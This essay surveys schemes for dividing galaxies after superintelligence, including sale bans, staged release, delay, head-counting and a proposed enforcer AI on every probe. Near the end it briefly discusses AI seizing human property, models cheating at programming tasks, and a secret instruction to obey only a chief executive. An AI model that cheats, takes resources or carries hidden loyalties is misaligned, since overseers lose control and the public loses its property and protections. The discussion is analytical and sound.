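People also disagree about whether concentrated ownership would do any harm. Zvi thinks a long and rich life is enough whoever owns Andromeda, which treats galaxies as luxuries. The reply is that more matter and energy could extend a person's life. The hydrogen in a large galaxy could supply one person with 10 kilowatts for more than 10^44 years, and the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live 1,000 times as long. This difference seems too remote to be important for a single life, and nobody knows whether matter will last that long. It is more important to someone who wants as many descendants as possible,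 because each additional galaxy is worth almost as much to them as the last.

The prospect of such a division could also do harm much sooner. If people expect their wealth when superintelligence arrives to fix their place forever, they have reason to take reckless risks to get rich before then and to fight any safety rule that delays them. The supplement itself warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position. Reserving a tenth for altruists seems too weak a remedy, since anyone could fund a few visible good works and then apply.

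### Claims that nobody can sell

Governments could instead ban people from selling their claims. The law already does this for some things that people may badly need later. Most countries ban the sale of kidneys, Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security payments, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The ban would also have to cover loans secured on a claim and thousand-year leases, because both can amount to a sale.

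Such a ban would prevent a repeat of the Russian vouchers, but it would be hard to enforce. An owner uses a distant galaxy by giving instructions to the probe that settles it. A billionaire could pay a million people to give their probes certain instructions, without buying their claims. To stop this, an official would have to decide whether each person's instructions were sincere.

A ban also doesn't settle what happens when an owner dies. If owners can leave their claims to anyone, the rich can buy promises of inheritance. If the claims lapse, someone has to redistribute them. One compromise would let people sell part of their share but never their last galaxy. Everyone would keep something, whatever mistakes they made, and most mutually beneficial trades could still happen.

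### Releasing resources in stages

Staged release leaves most resources without an owner, so later generations can correct a bad start. Governments could set the stages by date, as the supplement suggests, or by distance. For example, they might allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, later decide on the region between 1,000 and 2,000 light years away, and so on outwards.

These two versions give away very different amounts at the start. A tenth of everything is 2 billion galaxies. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years contains roughly ten million stars, which is about one for every 800 people and less than a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. Release by distance is therefore much more cautious, though the first owners would still receive more energy than humanity has ever used.

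It also allows time to think, although the amount depends on how fast the probes travel. A probe at 90% of the speed of light takes 1,111 years to reach the edge of the first sphere. A radio message from Earth takes 1,000 years, so people on Earth have 111 years after the launch to decide what the probe may do next without making it wait. In general, for a distance D in light years and a speed v as a fraction of the speed of light, they have:

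D / v − D years

For Andromeda, the time to decide is almost 280,000 years. But if the probes travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, the time to decide about the second region falls to one year. A speed limit on probes would therefore make staged release work better, and it would have little downside if nobody else was racing to the same stars. The probes would also have to obey the message when it arrived.

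### Postponing every claim

In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill argues for delaying decisions about deep space until countries agree on how to make them. The possible rules include an outright ban on taking resources, a requirement for broad international approval, and temporary restrictions.

Delay is astonishingly cheap. Because the universe is expanding, the distance that a signal from Earth can ever cover shrinks by one light year each year. The number of galaxies within range depends on the cube of that distance, so the yearly loss is about:

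3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) × 20 billion ≈ 3.6 galaxies

Waiting a century to decide how to allocate resources beyond the solar system would put 360 galaxies out of reach, less than one in every 50 million of those reachable now. Even a slight chance that waiting would lead to a better decision is worth far more than the galaxies lost.

The best objection to delay is that a fair agreement could become harder to reach, because a country that had already built superintelligence might see no reason to share. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing now on who must approve the first probes and deciding each country's share later, though they still couldn't be sure that a country with superintelligence would keep the agreement.

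A ban would also have to stop every launch, because one self-copying probe could settle galaxy after galaxy. Enforcement should be easy at first. Accelerating one kilogram to 90% of the speed of light takes as much energy as humanity uses in about an hour and a half, which is too much to hide. But a country that could collect 1% of the Sun's output could supply the same energy in well under a millionth of a second. An agreement would therefore need inspectors at the big solar collectors before anyone had built many of them.

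People might use the delay to consult AI. Replying to readers of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one co-author says that humans should in practice hand most of these questions to AI systems, and that the epilogue only sketches what an answer could look like. Some readers prefer an older idea called coherent extrapolated volition, under which AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One reader objects that a version of oneself who has thought for 1,000 years may have become a stranger with alien wishes. The co-author concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. Delay at least gives people time to check an AI's advice before acting on it.

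### People who copy themselves and states that count heads

All these schemes need a rule for who counts as a person. If superintelligence makes it possible to copy human minds, equal shares per person would reward people for copying themselves. Someone who doubled their number of copies every day would outnumber the rest of humanity after 33 days.

If resources are distributed once, to everyone alive on a date already past, groups cannot gain a larger share by multiplying, whether or not people can sell their claims. Staged release is much more exposed to this problem, because each new round gives groups another reason to multiply. This could happen even without digital copies. A community of 100,000 people that grew by 2% a year would number about 40 trillion after 1,000 years, if it had enough room, and would receive almost everything in the later rounds.

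One remedy is to treat all the copies of a person as one claimant. This works for recent copies, but after a few centuries apart they might differ as much as siblings do, and each could reasonably demand a share. The alternative is to give each person alive today one share for all their descendants to divide, so that nobody gains by multiplying. But children in large families would receive less through no fault of their own, and today's population would determine everyone's share forever, which staged release was meant to avoid. No rule seems to stop people from gaining by copying themselves while also giving newcomers an equal claim. Postponing the allocation doesn't solve this problem either, and it gives people time to multiply before anyone counts them.

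States could disagree over whether to divide galaxies by population or by wealth. If every person had an equal share, China, with 17% of the world's people, could claim about 3.4 billion galaxies, and the United States could claim about 840 million. If shares followed wealth, the United States would get roughly a third of the total, or more than 6 billion. The date of the count would also matter, because United Nations projections show China's share of world population falling to about 6% by 2100 and Nigeria's rising from 3% to nearly 5%. China would therefore prefer to count people now and Nigeria would prefer to wait, so they could disagree about postponement even if both accepted equal shares per person.

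Giving claims to individuals would avoid some of this. It would also give dissidents claims of their own, which is important if a dictatorship would otherwise design the future societies of whole galaxies. But a government could threaten to jail citizens who didn't use their claims as it directed. A ban on selling claims would not prevent this, because the government would not need to buy them. Protection would have to come from rules that apply in the new settlements, such as a right to leave.

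### An enforcer on every probe

If a settler in Andromeda broke those rules or took a neighbouring galaxy, people on Earth would learn of it 2.5 million years later, and any force they sent would need at least as long to arrive. That total delay of at least five million years is short compared with the trillions of years the smallest stars burn, so a patient settler might still fear punishment. But it is also ample time to fortify a galaxy, and each neighbour would prefer that somebody else spend the resources to attack it.

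Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes several dangers besides theft. Settlers in a free-for-all might waste much of what they take by racing each other. Some might create suffering on an enormous scale, and others might trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, if the laws of nature allow one. Even if the risk in each galaxy is small, the total risk across billions of galaxies can be large. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one in 10 billion chance of going wrong in one of these ways, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − e^−2, or about 86%.

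The essay develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement, that every probe should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short common code. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. The nightwatchman would work as follows:

- Before the first launch, people on Earth agree on the code and build the AI. No probe may leave without it.
- At each new star, the AI keeps enough power to defeat anyone else there. It inspects large factories and new AI systems so that none can become a threat to it.
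- It lets a new probe leave only if that probe carries a copy of the AI and obeys limits on racing.
- It stops the few things that the code forbids, such as seizing other people's stars, and otherwise lets the settlers govern themselves.
- It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote.

The AI could also enforce contracts, which would otherwise be nearly impossible over such distances. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to fill part of his territory with hedonium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in Andromeda, agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before the news reaches him. A nightwatchman AI in Andromeda could check Andy's computers.

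The nightwatchman proposal is the only one here that deals directly with distant cheats. It would enforce bans on selling claims and make each probe wait for its next permission. But the nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable. Across 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the chance of failure at each star would have to be below one in 2 × 10^21 for the expected number of failures to be less than one. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect, but the copies would still contain any flaw in the original design. If all the nightwatchmen had the same flaw, whoever found it could take over every settlement. Forethought suggests using several different designs, but concedes that this raises the chance that at least one of them is faulty.

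Changing the code by a vote counted on Earth would be hard, because the probes have to travel out, the settlers' votes have to come back, and the result has to go out again. There would be time for all three journeys only within a third of the maximum range, which contains 1/27 of the volume, so at most 4% of galaxies could take part in the vote and learn the result. For the rest, the original code would be final unless Earth changed it without hearing from them. Making changes easy to send would also be dangerous, because anyone who forged one could rule wherever it arrived.

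Many people would also hate to live under permanent inspection by a power that nobody can remove. Forethought replies that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others, and most lives might come after that point. But suffering inside a galaxy would then go unchecked. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It seems right to treat this as decisive, because without that guarantee the scheme would amount to a permanent world government with no opposition. Nobody can give such a guarantee today, which is also a good reason for delay.

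### Whether property would survive at all

*On owning galaxies* argues that claims to space resources will not mean anything once superintelligence exists, contrary to what all the schemes for handing them out assume. Property consists of entries in government databases, and it lasts only while someone with enough force defends it. The Aztecs had much gold but could not keep it from the better-armed Spanish. An AI far more powerful than any army could take whatever it liked, or talk people into signing their property away. If there were many such AIs, they might respect each other's property but not humans', much as people make contracts with each other but not with dogs. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

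The comparison with the Aztecs works only if the AI wants the resources for itself, as the Spanish wanted gold. The Spanish arrived with their own aims, but people build AI and try to choose its aims. The main disagreement is about how well they can do this.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in a comment on *On owning galaxies* that the survival of property is one possibility among many. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI does not pursue the aims its makers intended. But AI companies today train their models to follow published rules, which tell them to serve users well and obey the law. If that still works for superintelligence, he expects that officials will ask it for advice and get good advice, and that the new economy will grow out of the old one with money intact. He thinks the rich people in charge would want this, and no one else would have time to organise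 a revolution.

Readers raise two objections to this reply. Some doubt that the training works, since models that supposedly follow the rules have cheated at programming tasks. Others think it could work so well that whoever writes the rules could abuse it. For example, a chief executive might secretly add an instruction to obey only the chief executive. Alexander answers that the company's safety researchers would have to help and keep quiet, and that several groups of safety researchers at OpenAI have already quit, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors. This is a fair answer about one executive acting alone, but it is much weaker against another reader's suggestion that a whole company might act against everyone outside it, because then nobody inside would have a reason to object.

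Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* also describes ways property could end without a disaster. The first superintelligences might rule like benevolent gods and remove inequalities, either at once or after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two.

Zvi lists six conditions that must hold for investors to end up owning galaxies. Machines must replace all labour, and the universe must remain a place where humans thrive. Humans must still own most capital and make sensible decisions about it, even though far cleverer minds exist. Governments must not redistribute much, and everyone must respect property rights no matter how large the holdings are or how much time passes. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be only 26%. The conditions are probably linked, which would raise the figure, but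 several seem less likely than 80%.

Even where property survives, owning something may not mean controlling it. Alexander quotes an ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasters, in which billionaires become trillionaires but always rank below the tiny group of people who control the AI. In that world, people could use the galaxies they owned only if that group let them. Someone who wants the stars shared fairly would then have more reason to care about who controls superintelligence than about how many galaxies each person receives on paper.
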